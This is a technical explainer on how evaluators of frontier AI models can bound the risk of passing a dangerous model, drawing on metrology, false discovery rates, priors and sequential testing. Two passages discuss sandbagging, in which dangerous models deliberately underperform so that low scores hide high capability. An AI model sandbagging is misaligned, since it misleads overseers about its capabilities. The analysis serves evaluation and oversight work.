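In the ball-bearing example, the joint risk and the conditional false accept risk are almost equal because most bearings pass. Factories usually aim for most of their products to pass, so confusing the two risks does little harm there. But AI capabilities tend to rise from one generation of models to the next, so a population that starts well below a threshold may later be mostly above it.

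The table shows what happens as the population mean rises while the threshold, the test and the spread of the population stay the same.

| Population mean | Models over the threshold | Models that pass | Joint risk | Share of passes that are wrong | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2.3% | 96% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 27% |
| 90 | 16% | 81% | 3.5% | 4.2% | 22% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 7.4% | 15% | 15% |
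| 115 | 93% | 9% | 4.0% | 44% | 4.2% |
| 125 | 99% | 1.3% | 0.8% | 65% | 0.8% |

The joint risk peaks at about 7.7%, when the mean is around 103, and then falls. It is only slightly higher at a mean of 115 than at a mean of 90, but the share of passes that are wrong is 4% at 90 and 44% at 115. At a mean of 125, the joint risk is 0.8%, but about two-thirds of the models that pass are over the threshold.

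JCGM 106 partly explains this by noting that there is less opportunity for wrong decisions when a process rarely produces items near the limit. A population far below the threshold has few dangerous models to pass by mistake. In a population far above it, almost every model is dangerous, but few score low enough to pass. The joint risk is low in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

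When the population mean is at the threshold and the rule is simple acceptance, the integral can be solved exactly, and the joint risk is arctan(*u*ₘ/*u*₀)/2π, with the angle in radians. This gives the 7.4% in the table. Reducing the test's uncertainty from 5 points to 1 would lower the risk to 1.6%, and doubling it to 10 would raise the risk to 12.5%.

The miss rate also improves as the population becomes more dangerous. It falls from 27% to 0.8% because the models over the threshold are, on average, further over it and so easier to catch. But a pass becomes less trustworthy. Of 10,000 models drawn from the population with a mean of 125, only 62 conform, and 44 of these pass. The other 9,938 are over the threshold, and 83 of them pass. So 83 of the 127 passes are false.

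A regulator who tracked only the joint risk could see it fall from 4.0% to 0.8% and conclude the testing regime had become safer. Also tracking the pass rate would help, since it falls from 9% to 1.3% over the same range. If evaluators believed the population mean was 125 and several models in a row passed, they would have reason to doubt either that belief or the test.

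## How a limit on one risk constrains the other

Global consumer's risk adds up the specific risks of all the models that pass, so a cap on specific risk also caps global risk. But models that are probably over the threshold can still pass under a cap on global risk alone.

### Global risk as a sum of specific risks

The formula for global risk uses the joint density of true capability and score, g₀(η) h(ηₘ | η). This density also factorises the other way round:

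g₀(η) h(ηₘ | η) = h₀(ηₘ) g(η | ηₘ)

This equation is a rearrangement of Bayes' theorem. The new term, h₀(ηₘ), is the density of scores across the whole population, or how often each score occurs. The other term on the right is the posterior.

Global risk is the integral of the joint density over capabilities above *T* and scores up to *A*. Using the right-hand side, and integrating over capability first, gives

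global consumer's risk = ∫ h₀(ηₘ) [ ∫ g(η | ηₘ) dη ] dηₘ, with η from *T* to ∞ and ηₘ from −∞ to *A*

The inner integral is the posterior probability that a model with the score ηₘ is over the threshold, which is its specific consumer's risk, *R*(ηₘ). So

global consumer's risk = ∫ *R*(ηₘ) h₀(ηₘ) dηₘ, with ηₘ from −∞ to *A*

The OIML edition of JCGM 106 gives both factorisations but calculates global risk only from the first. Göb and colleagues use the second, writing global risk as specific risk weighted by how often each result occurs.

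Dividing by the probability of passing makes the weights add up to one. The result, the conditional false accept risk, is therefore the average specific risk of the models that pass.

In the running example with simple acceptance, 6,726 of 10,000 models score 95 or less, and 79 of these are over the threshold, so their average specific risk is 1.2%. Another 1,418 models score between 95 and 100, and 266 of these are over the threshold, so their average is 19%. Over all 8,144 passes the average is 4.2%, which equals the conditional false accept risk given earlier. The models scoring between 95 and 100 make up about a sixth of the passes and three-quarters of the false passes.

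### What each cap guarantees

Suppose no model passes with a specific risk above some cap *c*. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the conditional false accept risk is at most *c*. The global risk is smaller still, because it is that average multiplied by the probability of passing:

global consumer's risk ≤ *c* × P(pass) ≤ *c*

This holds for any prior and any test, as long as both risks are calculated from the same ones.

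A limit on the share of passes that are wrong does not impose the same limit on each passed model's specific risk. Simple acceptance keeps the share of wrong passes within 5%, yet a model that scores 100 passes with a specific risk of 33%. About a quarter of the passed models have a specific risk above 5%, but the many low scorers keep the average down. The 5% limit on wrong passes would even allow an acceptance limit of 100.9, which is above the threshold, and a model with that score has a specific risk of 39%.

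In calibration, too, an instrument can meet a 2% limit on global risk while its specific risk is close to 50%. *Global and Specific Risk*, a newsletter article for calibration specialists, attributes this to guidance from ILAC, the international body for laboratory accreditation.

A limit on the average specific risk gives a weak guarantee about individual models. If the average is *q*, the share of passed models with a risk of *c* or more is at most *q*/*c*, since otherwise those models alone would push the average above *q*. With an average of 4.2%, at most 8.5% of passed models can have a risk of 50% or more.

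In a safer population, a limit on global consumer's risk may not require any testing. If the population mean is 80, only 2.3% of models are over the threshold, so passing every model meets a 5% limit on the share of models wrongly passed. A model that scored 115 would then pass despite a specific risk of 96%.

Neither kind of cap controls the miss rate. Suppose 1% of models are over the threshold and the test scores are pure noise. Every model then has a specific risk of 1%, whatever its score, so a 5% cap on specific risk lets every model pass, and the miss rate is 100%.

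### The price in false fails

Capping the risk of each model is much stricter than capping the average at the same figure, and it fails many more conforming models.

| Rule | Acceptance limit | Risk at the limit | Share of passes that are wrong | Conforming models that fail, as a share of all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5% of passes wrong | 100.9 | 39% | 5% | 5% |
| Simple acceptance | 100 | 33% | 4.2% | 6% |
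| At most 5% risk for each pass | 93.3 | 5% | 0.7% | 23% |
| At most 1% risk for each pass | 89.5 | 1% | 0.14% | 36% |

Replacing simple acceptance with a 5% cap on each model's risk reduces the false passes among 10,000 models from 345 to 41. It also raises the false fails from 614 to 2,292, so about 60% of the models that fail actually conform. The cap adds between five and six false fails for each false pass it avoids.

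Tightening the cap further, from 5% to 1%, avoids only 34 more false passes and adds about 1,300 false fails, or 38 for each false pass avoided. This ratio is higher than in the previous step because the guard band expands into scores at which nearly all models conform. At a score with specific risk *R*, failing the models instead of passing them causes (1 − *R*)/*R* false fails for each false pass avoided. That ratio is 2 at a score of 100, 19 at 93.3 and 99 at 89.5.

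JCGM 106 notes that, for a given population and test, reducing the consumer's risk always increases the producer's risk. A more precise test can reduce both. In an example from the guide, making an instrument five times as precise reduces the global producer's risk from 1.5% to 0.07% and also lowers the consumer's risk. In the running example, cutting the measurement uncertainty from 5 points to 2 would let evaluators keep the 5% cap on consumer's risk for each model while reducing false fails from 23% of all models to 9%.

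### When each error has a fixed cost

The exchange rate between the two errors suggests a way to choose the cap. Suppose every false fail costs 1 unit, every false pass costs ω units and right decisions cost nothing. For a model with specific risk *R*, passing has an expected cost of ω*R* and failing has an expected cost of 1 − *R*. Passing is the cheaper choice when

*R* < 1/(1 + ω)

The cutoff is 1% if a false pass is 99 times as bad as a false fail, and 5% if it is 19 times as bad.

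This rule considers one model at a time, but it also minimises the average cost over the whole population. Under any rule, the average cost per model is

∫ ω*R*(ηₘ) h₀(ηₘ) dηₘ over passing scores + ∫ [1 − *R*(ηₘ)] h₀(ηₘ) dηₘ over failing scores

The first integral is ω times the global consumer's risk, and the second is the global producer's risk. Each score contributes to one integral or the other, and the decision at one score doesn't change what any other score contributes. Choosing the decision that contributes less at every score therefore gives the lowest possible total. An evaluator who cares only about the model being tested and one who cares only about the long-run average should use the same cutoff.

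The result holds only if the costs are fixed and add up across models, the probabilities are right, and the decisions are independent. It fails, for example, if a regulator may approve only three models a year. If the harm from a false pass grows with the distance above the threshold, specific risk alone no longer determines the decision, and the evaluator should compare expected harm with the expected cost of failing the model. Whether losses from frontier models can be averaged at all is a separate question.

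With a cost ratio of 99, the rules in the running example have very different expected costs per model, measured in false fails:

| Rule | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| At most 1% risk for each pass | 0.43 |
| At most 5% risk for each pass | 0.63 |
| Fail every model without testing it | 0.84 |
| At most 1% of passes wrong | 0.84 |
| Simple acceptance | 3.5 |

Simple acceptance causes about four times the loss of failing every model untested, even though 96% of its passes are right. Limiting the share of passes that are wrong to 1% is no better than failing them all. It puts the acceptance limit at 94.5, where one dangerous model passes for every 99 conforming ones, and the harm from that model exactly cancels the benefit of passing the other 99. The ratio of harm to benefit makes 1% the right cutoff, but the test has no value when that cutoff is applied to the average across passing models.

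### The same distinction in multiple testing

Statisticians ran into this problem when new instruments let them test thousands of hypotheses at once. *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (Efron, 2008) discusses a study that compared the activity of 6,033 genes in 52 men with prostate cancer and 50 healthy men. The null hypothesis for each gene is that its activity doesn't differ between the groups. Reporting a gene as different is a "discovery", or a "false discovery" if the null hypothesis is true. In AI testing, a pass corresponds to the discovery that a model is below the threshold, and a false pass to a false discovery.

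In Efron's model, a gene is null with probability *p*₀. Its test statistic *z* has density *f*₀(*z*) if it is null, and the density over all genes is *f*(*z*). The local false discovery rate is the probability that a gene with exactly the value *z* is null:

fdr(*z*) = *p*₀*f*₀(*z*) / *f*(*z*)

The overall rate, Fdr(*z*), is the probability that a gene is null given only that its statistic is at least as extreme as *z*. Efron shows that it equals the average of the local rate over all values at least as extreme as *z*. This is the averaging identity again, with the local rate as specific risk and the overall rate as conditional false accept risk. The identity requires the two-group model to be right, but the genes don't have to be independent.

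In the prostate study, the local rate at extreme values is about twice the overall rate, so the least convincing gene on a list is about twice as likely to be a false discovery as the average gene on it. In the running example, the same ratio is nearly eight at a score of 100.

#### Storey's reading of the overall rate

In 1995, Benjamini and Hochberg published the best-known method for controlling false discoveries. They defined the false discovery rate as the expected share of discoveries that are false, counting the share as zero when there are no discoveries. Their procedure keeps this rate below a chosen level if the tests are independent, and later work extended the guarantee to some kinds of dependence.

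Storey (2003), in *The Positive False Discovery Rate*, objects to counting experiments without discoveries as successes. If half of all experiments produce no discoveries, a false discovery rate of 10% means that the average share of false discoveries in the other half is 20%. Storey calls this average share the positive false discovery rate.

The difference between the two rates matters most when there is only one test. For a single model, the share of false passes is either 0 or 1, so Benjamini and Hochberg's rate is the probability that the model is over the threshold and passes, which is the global consumer's risk. Storey's rate is the conditional false accept risk. The two risks differ widely when almost every model is dangerous, as in the population with a mean of 125.

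Storey proves that, for any number of tests, the positive rate equals the probability that a hypothesis is null given that its statistic falls in the rejection region. The theorem assumes that the cases are independent draws from the same mixture of null and non-null, and that the rejection region is fixed in advance. The strength of the real effects may vary, as long as it follows a probability distribution. The result also holds approximately for many weakly dependent tests. In a simulation with statistics perfectly correlated in groups of ten, the theoretical rate was 13.7%, and the actual rate was 4.1% with 100 tests and 13.2% with 5,000.

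Storey also proposes giving each case a "q-value", usually the overall rate if the cutoff were set exactly at that case. In the running example, a model that scores 95 has a q-value of 1.2% and a specific risk of 9%. Storey considers both measures valuable but prefers the q-value if researchers report only one, because anyone testing thousands of genes has to control the number of false positives on the list. That reason barely applies to a single model. The q-value is low because the average includes models that scored 70 or 80, and their lower risk is no reassurance about a model that scored 95.

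Efron (2008), in *Rejoinder*, endorses using the overall rate to choose the list and the local rate to show how certain each item on it is.

#### The best rule for a cap on the average

Suppose a regulator caps the share of passes that are wrong. Many rules would meet the cap, and the best one passes as many conforming models as possible. Cai (2008), in *Comment*, summarises a theorem that he and Wenguang Sun published the year before. Among rules that meet a given limit on false discoveries, a cutoff on the local false discovery rate misses the fewest real effects. The local rate corresponds to specific risk, so specific risk is the right basis for ranking cases even when the limit applies to the average.

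The theorem uses marginal rates, meaning the expected number of errors divided by the expected number of decisions of that kind. It also assumes that the null share and both densities are known. In practice, researchers estimate them and accept cases in order of estimated local rate, lowest first, for as long as the running average of those rates stays within the limit. With good enough estimates, this procedure approaches the performance of the ideal rule as the number of tests grows.

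Under this procedure, low-risk models can allow a high-risk one to pass. Suppose five models have specific risks of 0.5%, 0.5%, 1%, 1% and 20%. Their average is 4.6%, so all five pass under a 5% limit on the average. The fifth would fail if it were submitted alone.

#### The last discovery on the list

In *The edge of discovery*, Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022) argue that researchers should ask whether each discovery is worth including, rather than whether the list is good on average. They reran simulations from Benjamini and Hochberg's original paper. In some settings, the procedure kept the false discovery rate at 5%, but the last discovery on the list was false more than 30% of the time. The gap is similar to that between 4.2% and 33% under simple acceptance.

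They derive the same cutoff of 1/(1 + ω) from the costs of the two errors. They also point out that someone with a cutoff of 10% should never be satisfied with a 10% false discovery rate, because the resulting list would be worth no more than an empty one.

Their alternative procedure works on p-values, where a p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. With *m* tests, it accepts the *k* smallest p-values, choosing *k* to minimise

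*p*₍*k*₎ − ℓ*k*/*m*

where *p*₍*k*₎ is the *k*-th smallest p-value and ℓ is the chosen level. The idea is that null p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they are about 1/*m* apart if every hypothesis is null. Where p-values are packed five times as densely as that, at most about a fifth of them should be null. With ℓ = 0.2, the procedure extends the list until the density falls below this level. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure instead looks at the density of the whole list, so a dense start can make up for a sparse end.

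Soloff and colleagues prove that the probability of a false last discovery is exactly *p*₀ℓ. The theorem assumes independent cases from the two-group model, evenly spread null p-values and ℓ no greater than 1. If smaller p-values are also always stronger evidence of a real effect, the last discovery has the highest local rate on the list, and the expected value of that rate is *p*₀ℓ. This is an average over repeated experiments, so the highest rate on a particular list can exceed it. In their simulations, the guarantee failed when the tests were correlated, and the cap on the highest local rate failed when smaller p-values were not always stronger evidence.

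For AI models, the equivalent of that last assumption is that a lower score always means a lower risk, but sandbagging can make this false. Suppose 5% of the models over the threshold deliberately underperform, with scores spread evenly between 20 and 80. In the running example, a model that scored 50 would then have a specific risk of 69%, compared with 32% for a model that scored 100. Few other models score as low as 50, so most models with that score are sandbagging. A single acceptance limit could cap the specific risk only if it were low enough to fail almost every model.

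### Why one score limit is not one risk limit

Even without sandbagging, the same score can correspond to different risks if evaluators measure some models more precisely than others. For example, a developer that runs a quarter as many independent tasks doubles the random error. The table uses the prior from the running example and varies only the measurement uncertainty.

| Measurement uncertainty | Risk at a score of 93.3 | Risk at a score of 100 | Acceptance limit for a 5% cap |
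|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03% | 42% | 97.0 |
| 5 | 5% | 33% | 93.3 |
| 10 | 12% | 24% | 86.7 |

An acceptance limit of 93.3 caps specific risk at 5% only when the uncertainty is 5 points. The same limit accepts models with a 12% specific risk when the uncertainty is 10 points, and rejects models that almost certainly conform when it is 2.

The average can hide this difference. If evaluators test half the models with an uncertainty of 5 and half with an uncertainty of 10, and use a limit of 93.3 for all of them, 2.1% of the passes are wrong overall. The rate is 0.7% for the more precisely tested models and 3.6% for the others.

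At a score of 100, the pattern reverses, and the roughest test gives the lowest risk. The prior risk is only 16%, and a rough test does little to change it. A test that measured nothing would leave every model at 16%, so under a 20% cap on specific risk, a developer could get any model passed by testing it badly enough. Any cap set above the prior risk can reward poor testing in this way. A separate limit on measurement uncertainty would prevent this.

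When precision varies, evaluators can apply one cutoff to specific risk and calculate a different acceptance limit for each level of precision. They could instead cap the share of passes that are wrong at each level separately, but this generally fails more conforming models than necessary for the same overall share of wrong passes. Cai and Sun, in *Simultaneous Testing of Grouped Hypotheses*, study the equivalent problem for hypotheses from groups with different characteristics. They find that the two usual approaches, pooling all the groups and analysing each one separately, make poor use of information about the groups.

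The same applies when priors differ between cases. In an example from Efron, a gene's local false discovery rate falls from 40% to 7% if researchers give it a 50% prior chance of being null instead of 90%.

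## Where the prior comes from, and limits that need none

Both consumer's risks depend on the prior, which the running example simply assumes. Evaluators of a real model have to find theirs somewhere.

### A prior from earlier items

Annex B of JCGM 106, in the OIML edition, starts with statistical process control, in which a factory regularly measures a sample of its output. The inspectors draw a histogram of the results and use its shape as the prior. The annex notes, however, that a reliable histogram usually needs a large sample and that the procedure ignores the uncertainty of the sample measurements.

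The annex's alternative needs only summary figures. The inspectors measure some items, each with standard uncertainty *ũ*, and calculate the mean of the results, *ȳ*, and their variance, *s*². They then imagine picking one of these items at random. Its true value may differ from *ȳ* because the items vary and because each measurement has an error, so the annex adds the two variances:

*y*₀ = *ȳ* and *u*₀² = *s*² + *ũ*²

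The prior is a normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation. The annex justifies the choice by the principle of maximum entropy, which is to use the distribution that adds the least information beyond those two figures.

This formula tends to make the prior too wide. The scatter of the results already includes measurement error, so adding *ũ*² counts that error twice if the errors are independent. In a large sample from the running example's population, *s*² would be about 125 and the formula would give a standard deviation of 12.2 instead of 10. That raises the specific risk at a score of 93.3 only slightly, from 5% to 6%.

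The assumption that the process is "stable and free of drift" matters much more. Suppose a developer's last five models scored 82, 86, 90, 94 and 98 on a test with a standard uncertainty of 5. The annex's formula gives a prior mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 7.5, so the next model has a 9% chance of being over the threshold of 100. But the formula doesn't account for the order of the scores, which rise by 4 points each time. A straight line fitted to them gives a prior mean of 102 and a standard deviation of 5.2, which raises the chance to 65%. If the next model then scores 93.3, its specific risk is 3% with the first prior and 24% with the second.

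### Populations a frontier model could belong to

Evaluators of frontier AI have far fewer cases than a factory, which can measure thousands of nearly identical items. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested over 30 models in its first two years, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

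The tested models are not a random sample, because developers can choose which ones to submit. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes reports that the two companies would not give AISI access to new models. If developers held back their most capable models, a prior based on the tested ones would be too optimistic.

The models also keep improving. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that performance in some areas doubles every eight months. Evaluators might use at least four populations, and these problems affect each one differently.

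One possible population is all models above some level of training compute. As of mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model may pose systemic risks. Epoch could not rule out another 22 models, partly because developers disclose too little. Its estimates of compute from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The listed models vary widely. Grok-3 used about 22 times as much compute as GPT-4, and three of the models generate video, so the distribution of weapons-related skill across the list would provide little information about a new language model. The population is also growing quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the same level by the end of 2028.

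The prior could also come from one developer's releases, which are more alike in their data and training methods. But there are few of them, and the newest is usually the most capable, as in the example of the five scores. Counting every version separately would overstate the sample size. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, are two versions of one model, so their results are not independent.

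Developers save many copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, which can show how a capability grew. But checkpoints share one design and one set of training data, so even a hundred of them provide little information about how much separate models differ. The finished model is also likely to be more capable than most of its checkpoints, so treating it as a random draw from them would underestimate its capability.

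A trend forecast allows for rising capability directly. *BRIDGE* (2026) projects the length of task, in human working time, at which the best models succeed half the time, and finds that it doubles about every six months. Such a forecast depends on the trend continuing and on the choice of scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that task difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady trend in human time may be uneven in difficulty, and evaluators who extrapolate on different scales will get different priors.

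### The reference class problem

The difficulty of choosing a population is an old problem in the philosophy of probability, and John Venn discussed it in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Every individual belongs to many classes, and the frequency of an outcome can differ between them. Suppose that nine in ten English people are harmed by living in Madeira, and nine in ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it. Both can be true, and neither figure is enough to decide whether an English person with tuberculosis should go.

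Hans Reichenbach, who gave the reference class problem its name, recommended the narrowest class with reliable statistics. For a frontier model, the data soon run out as the class narrows. There may be no earlier models from the same developer that are of similar size and were trained by the same new method. A wider class provides more data, but the data are less relevant, and Reichenbach's rule includes no method for weighing quantity against relevance. It also doesn't resolve cases like Venn's, where two classes overlap and there are no statistics for the overlap.

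JCGM 106 treats a probability as a degree of belief. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem also arises for degrees of belief, even though a belief can be about a single model. Evaluators who think their beliefs should reflect observed frequencies still have to decide which frequencies to use, while those who don't think so have little to constrain their prior. Hájek himself holds that probabilities are always relative to some condition. On this view, 9% and 65% are both correct probabilities for the developer's sixth model, because the 9% is conditional on the average and spread of the earlier scores and the 65% is conditional on their order as well.

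That doesn't make the two equally good for a decision. The evaluators know the order, and it is clearly relevant, so they should use it. The choice is harder when two populations each contain relevant information that the other lacks.

### Combining populations

Hierarchical Bayesian models offer a way to use several populations at once. Suppose that a developer's models vary around the developer's own average with variance *σ*², and that these averages vary across the industry with variance *τ*². After *n* releases by one developer, the best estimate of its average is

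*B* × (industry average) + (1 − *B*) × (average of its *n* releases), where *B* = (*σ*²/*n*) / (*σ*²/*n* + *τ*²)

If the industry average is 90, both standard deviations are 10, and a developer's single release has a capability of 105, the estimate is 97.5. If four releases average 105, the estimate is 102. The data therefore determine how much weight each population gets, though *τ* is hard to estimate when there are few developers.

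AI researchers have started to use hierarchical models to analyse test results. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) gives a simulated example in which two AI models of different ability answer three sets of questions, one of them small. A standard resampling method fails to detect the difference, because its 95% interval includes zero. A hierarchical model reduces the noise from the small set by using prior information about performance on the tasks.

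Pooling can't replace missing comparisons. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a joint model to nine benchmarks, linked by the AI models and supporting software they share. Its priors can fill in comparisons with little data, but if two groups of results have nothing in common, there is no data on how they relate. This could happen when a developer replaces its test suite. If no model has taken both the old and the new tests, the old scores can inform a prior on the new scale only if someone assumes how the two scales match.

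These methods also don't correct for drift by themselves. The formula above treats a developer's releases as interchangeable, so it wouldn't account for the rising scores in the earlier example. The evaluators would have to add a trend to the statistical model, along with a prior for how steep it is. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), a Bayesian framework for scoring language models, supports reusing earlier evidence "when justified", a condition that is difficult to meet for frontier models.

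### How much the prior changes the answer

In the running example, 93.3 is the highest score that passes under a 5% cap on specific risk. The table shows the risk at that score for other priors.

| Prior mean | Prior standard deviation 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.9% | 5% | 8% |
| 100 | 17% | 12% | 10% |
| 115 | 88% | 30% | 13% |

Moving the prior mean from 90 to 115 raises the risk sixfold when the prior's standard deviation is 10, and about a hundredfold when it is 5. As the prior gets wider, the risk in every row approaches 9%, its value when the prior is ignored. Making the prior too narrow therefore does more harm than choosing a poor mean with a realistic standard deviation.

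The risk can be this sensitive to the prior even when the test seems to dominate the prior. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) uses "contraction" to measure how much data sharpen a prior. Contraction is one minus the ratio of the posterior variance to the prior variance. In the running example the variance falls from 100 to 20, so contraction is 80%. Contraction describes the distribution as a whole, but the risk depends on the upper tail, which a small shift in the mean can change a lot.

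Reducing the test's measurement uncertainty makes the choice of prior less important. With an uncertainty of 2 instead of 5, the acceptance limit for a 5% cap on the risk is 97.0, and moving the prior mean to 115 raises the risk at that limit to only 12%.

The score can also cast doubt on the prior. If the prior mean were 115 and the standard deviation 10, only 2.6% of models would score 93.3 or less. Evaluators who saw such a score should suspect either the prior or the test, but they can't determine from one result which is at fault. If they can't agree on a prior, they could instead limit an error rate that doesn't depend on one.

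### Capping the miss rate at the threshold

A model's chance of passing, given its true capability, depends only on the test and falls as capability rises. Among models at or over the threshold, those exactly at the threshold are therefore the most likely to pass. If the evaluators limit the chance of passing to 5% for a model exactly at the threshold, no model over the threshold has a higher chance, however capability is distributed in the population.

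In the running example, this requires an acceptance limit of 91.8, the same as for a 5% cap on specific risk with the prior ignored. But the guarantee here is that at most 5% of the models over the threshold will pass. The global consumer's risk is also at most 5%, since it never exceeds the miss rate.

The specific risk has no such cap. A model that scores exactly 91.8 has a specific risk of 2.8% if the prior mean is 90 and 21% if the prior mean is 115.

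Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, develop tests of this kind for success counts. The null hypothesis is that the model's true success rate is at or above the threshold. The test rejects it only if the model succeeds so few times that a model at the threshold would rarely do as badly. The probabilities come from the exact binomial distribution, so the test works with small samples.

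The table applies an exact test to a threshold of 10%, with a miss rate of at most 5%. The last column shows how often a model with a true success rate of 2% would pass.

| Successes allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a 2% model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 56% |
| 1 | 46 | 77% |
| 2 | 61 | 88% |
| 3 | 76 | 93% |

All four versions protect equally well against passing a model at the threshold. The longer ones are less likely to fail a model well below the threshold, because a single lucky success is not enough to fail it.

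Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also reanalysed published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports that a model lacks a capability are statistically underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. For example, 20 trials with no successes can't support a claim that a model's success rate is below 1%, because a model with a true rate of 1% would produce that result 82% of the time.

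Detecting rare behaviours requires much larger tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that holding the miss rate to 5% requires 299 trials without a harmful output at a threshold of 1%, and about 3,000 at 0.1%. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. AdvBench, a well-known one, has 520. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would complete all 520 without a harmful output 59% of the time. These figures assume that the trials are independent.

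The limits from all these tests apply only to the success rate under the test conditions, so they can't rule out that better prompting or tools would raise it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues for this kind of reason that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on capabilities.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model testing in a way that makes the problem concrete. In their theoretical model, a test can only reveal a capability that the AI system has, so the highest level detected is never above the true one. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance of failing to detect that a system has crossed the threshold is

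exp(−*r* × *d*)

where *r* is the sensitivity and *d* is how far the system is over the threshold. A system exactly at the threshold is missed every time. The chance falls to 5% only when *d* reaches 3/*r*, or 10 points if *r* is 0.3 per point. Evaluators could still cap the miss rate at the threshold, but only by failing any system found to be within 10 points of it.

### Stopping a test early

A fixed test runs all its trials even when the answer is already clear. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a sequential version, based on the sequential probability ratio test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. They find that it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

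The evaluators choose two success rates to tell apart, such as 10% (the threshold) and 2%. After each trial they update a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far at 2% divided by their probability at 10%. A failed attempt multiplies the ratio by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, and a success multiplies it by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2. The evaluators pass the model when the ratio reaches 18 and fail it when the ratio drops to about 0.1. They choose these limits to hold the chance of passing a model with a 10% success rate to 5%, and the chance of failing a model with a 2% success rate to 10%.

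A model with no successes passes after 34 trials. One success delays the pass by 19 trials, and a model with two early successes fails. By Wald's approximation, a model with a true success rate of 2% needs about 46 trials on average, while the fixed test with the same two guarantees needs 76. An unlucky run can still take longer than the fixed test.

The stopping rule has to be part of the design. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), on automated driving, discusses extending a fixed test after a disappointing result. Suppose evaluators plan 29 trials with no successes allowed, see one success, and extend the test to 46 trials with one success allowed. Each test alone has a miss rate of at most 5% at the 10% threshold, but the combined procedure has a miss rate of 7.2%.

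### From an error rate to a verdict on the model

A cap on the miss rate describes how the test treats dangerous models. Whether a particular model that passed is dangerous also depends on how often safe models pass and on the odds before the test:

odds after a pass = odds before × (chance that a dangerous model passes / chance that a safe model passes)

A model with a harm rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 299 trials with no harmful outputs. A model with half that rate has only a 22% chance, so a pass is about 4.5 times as likely from the safer model. If the evaluators thought the two rates were equally likely beforehand, the probability that a model that passed has the higher rate is 18%. If they thought the odds were nine to one in favor of the higher rate, the probability is 67%.

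Kaur uses this relation to calculate how large a test should be. If deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two harm rates are equally likely beforehand, a clean result must shift the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of 100. For harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, this takes 915 trials. If the higher rate is nine times as likely beforehand, it takes 1,351. The required number of trials grows only with the logarithm of the prior odds, so a moderately larger test can sometimes settle a large disagreement about the prior.

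The miss rate may also be uncertain, because it depends on how well the testers draw out the model's abilities. Kaur recommends measuring it on a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. Developers often build such models but almost never report how often their procedure detects the capability in them. Even this check can mislead if the model under test sandbags and the reference model doesn't.

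### A guard band for an unknown spread

Calibration laboratories may lack only part of the prior. They know roughly where the errors of an instrument type are centred but often not how widely they spread. Keysight's *A Guard-Band Strategy for Managing False-Accept Risk* describes a guard band that Michael Dobbert designed for this situation. The guard band holds the global consumer's risk to 2%, the limit in a US calibration standard.

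The method assumes that the errors are normally distributed and centred between the limits −*T* and +*T*. If the spread of the errors is very small, almost every instrument is within the limits, so there are few bad ones to accept. If the spread is very large, most of the bad instruments are so far outside the limits that the test catches them. The global risk must therefore peak at some spread in between. Dobbert finds this peak numerically and narrows the acceptance limits until the risk at the peak is 2%.

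The result depends on the test uncertainty ratio, *T*/*U*, where *U* is the half-width of the 95% interval around a measurement (about two standard uncertainties).

| Test uncertainty ratio | Highest global risk with no guard band | Guard band, as a share of *U* |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.4% | 36% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 28% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 15% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 5% |
| 5 | 1.9% | −3% |

An approximate formula for the last column is 1.04 − exp(0.38 ln(ratio) − 0.54). For an instrument with limits of ±10 and *U* = 5, the ratio is 2 and the guard band is about 1.4, so readings within ±8.6 pass. The older practice of using all of *U* as the guard band would accept only readings within ±5 and reject many more good instruments. At a ratio of 5, the peak is below 2% without a guard band, so the formula gives a negative one and readings slightly outside the limits can pass.

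Like any limit on global risk, this one doesn't cap the specific risk of an individual instrument. Calculating that risk would require estimating the spread, which the method was designed to avoid.

It also doesn't carry over to AI capabilities, which have only an upper limit and where the main unknown is the centre of the population. Suppose evaluators treat the running example as centred on 90, which makes *T* and *U* both 10 points. The formula, extrapolated slightly beyond the range of Dobbert's data, puts the acceptance limit at 95.4. If the population stays centred on 90, this acceptance limit keeps the global risk to about 1% whatever the spread, since only one of the two limits applies. But if the next generation of models has a mean of 103 and a standard deviation of 3, the global risk is 5.3%.

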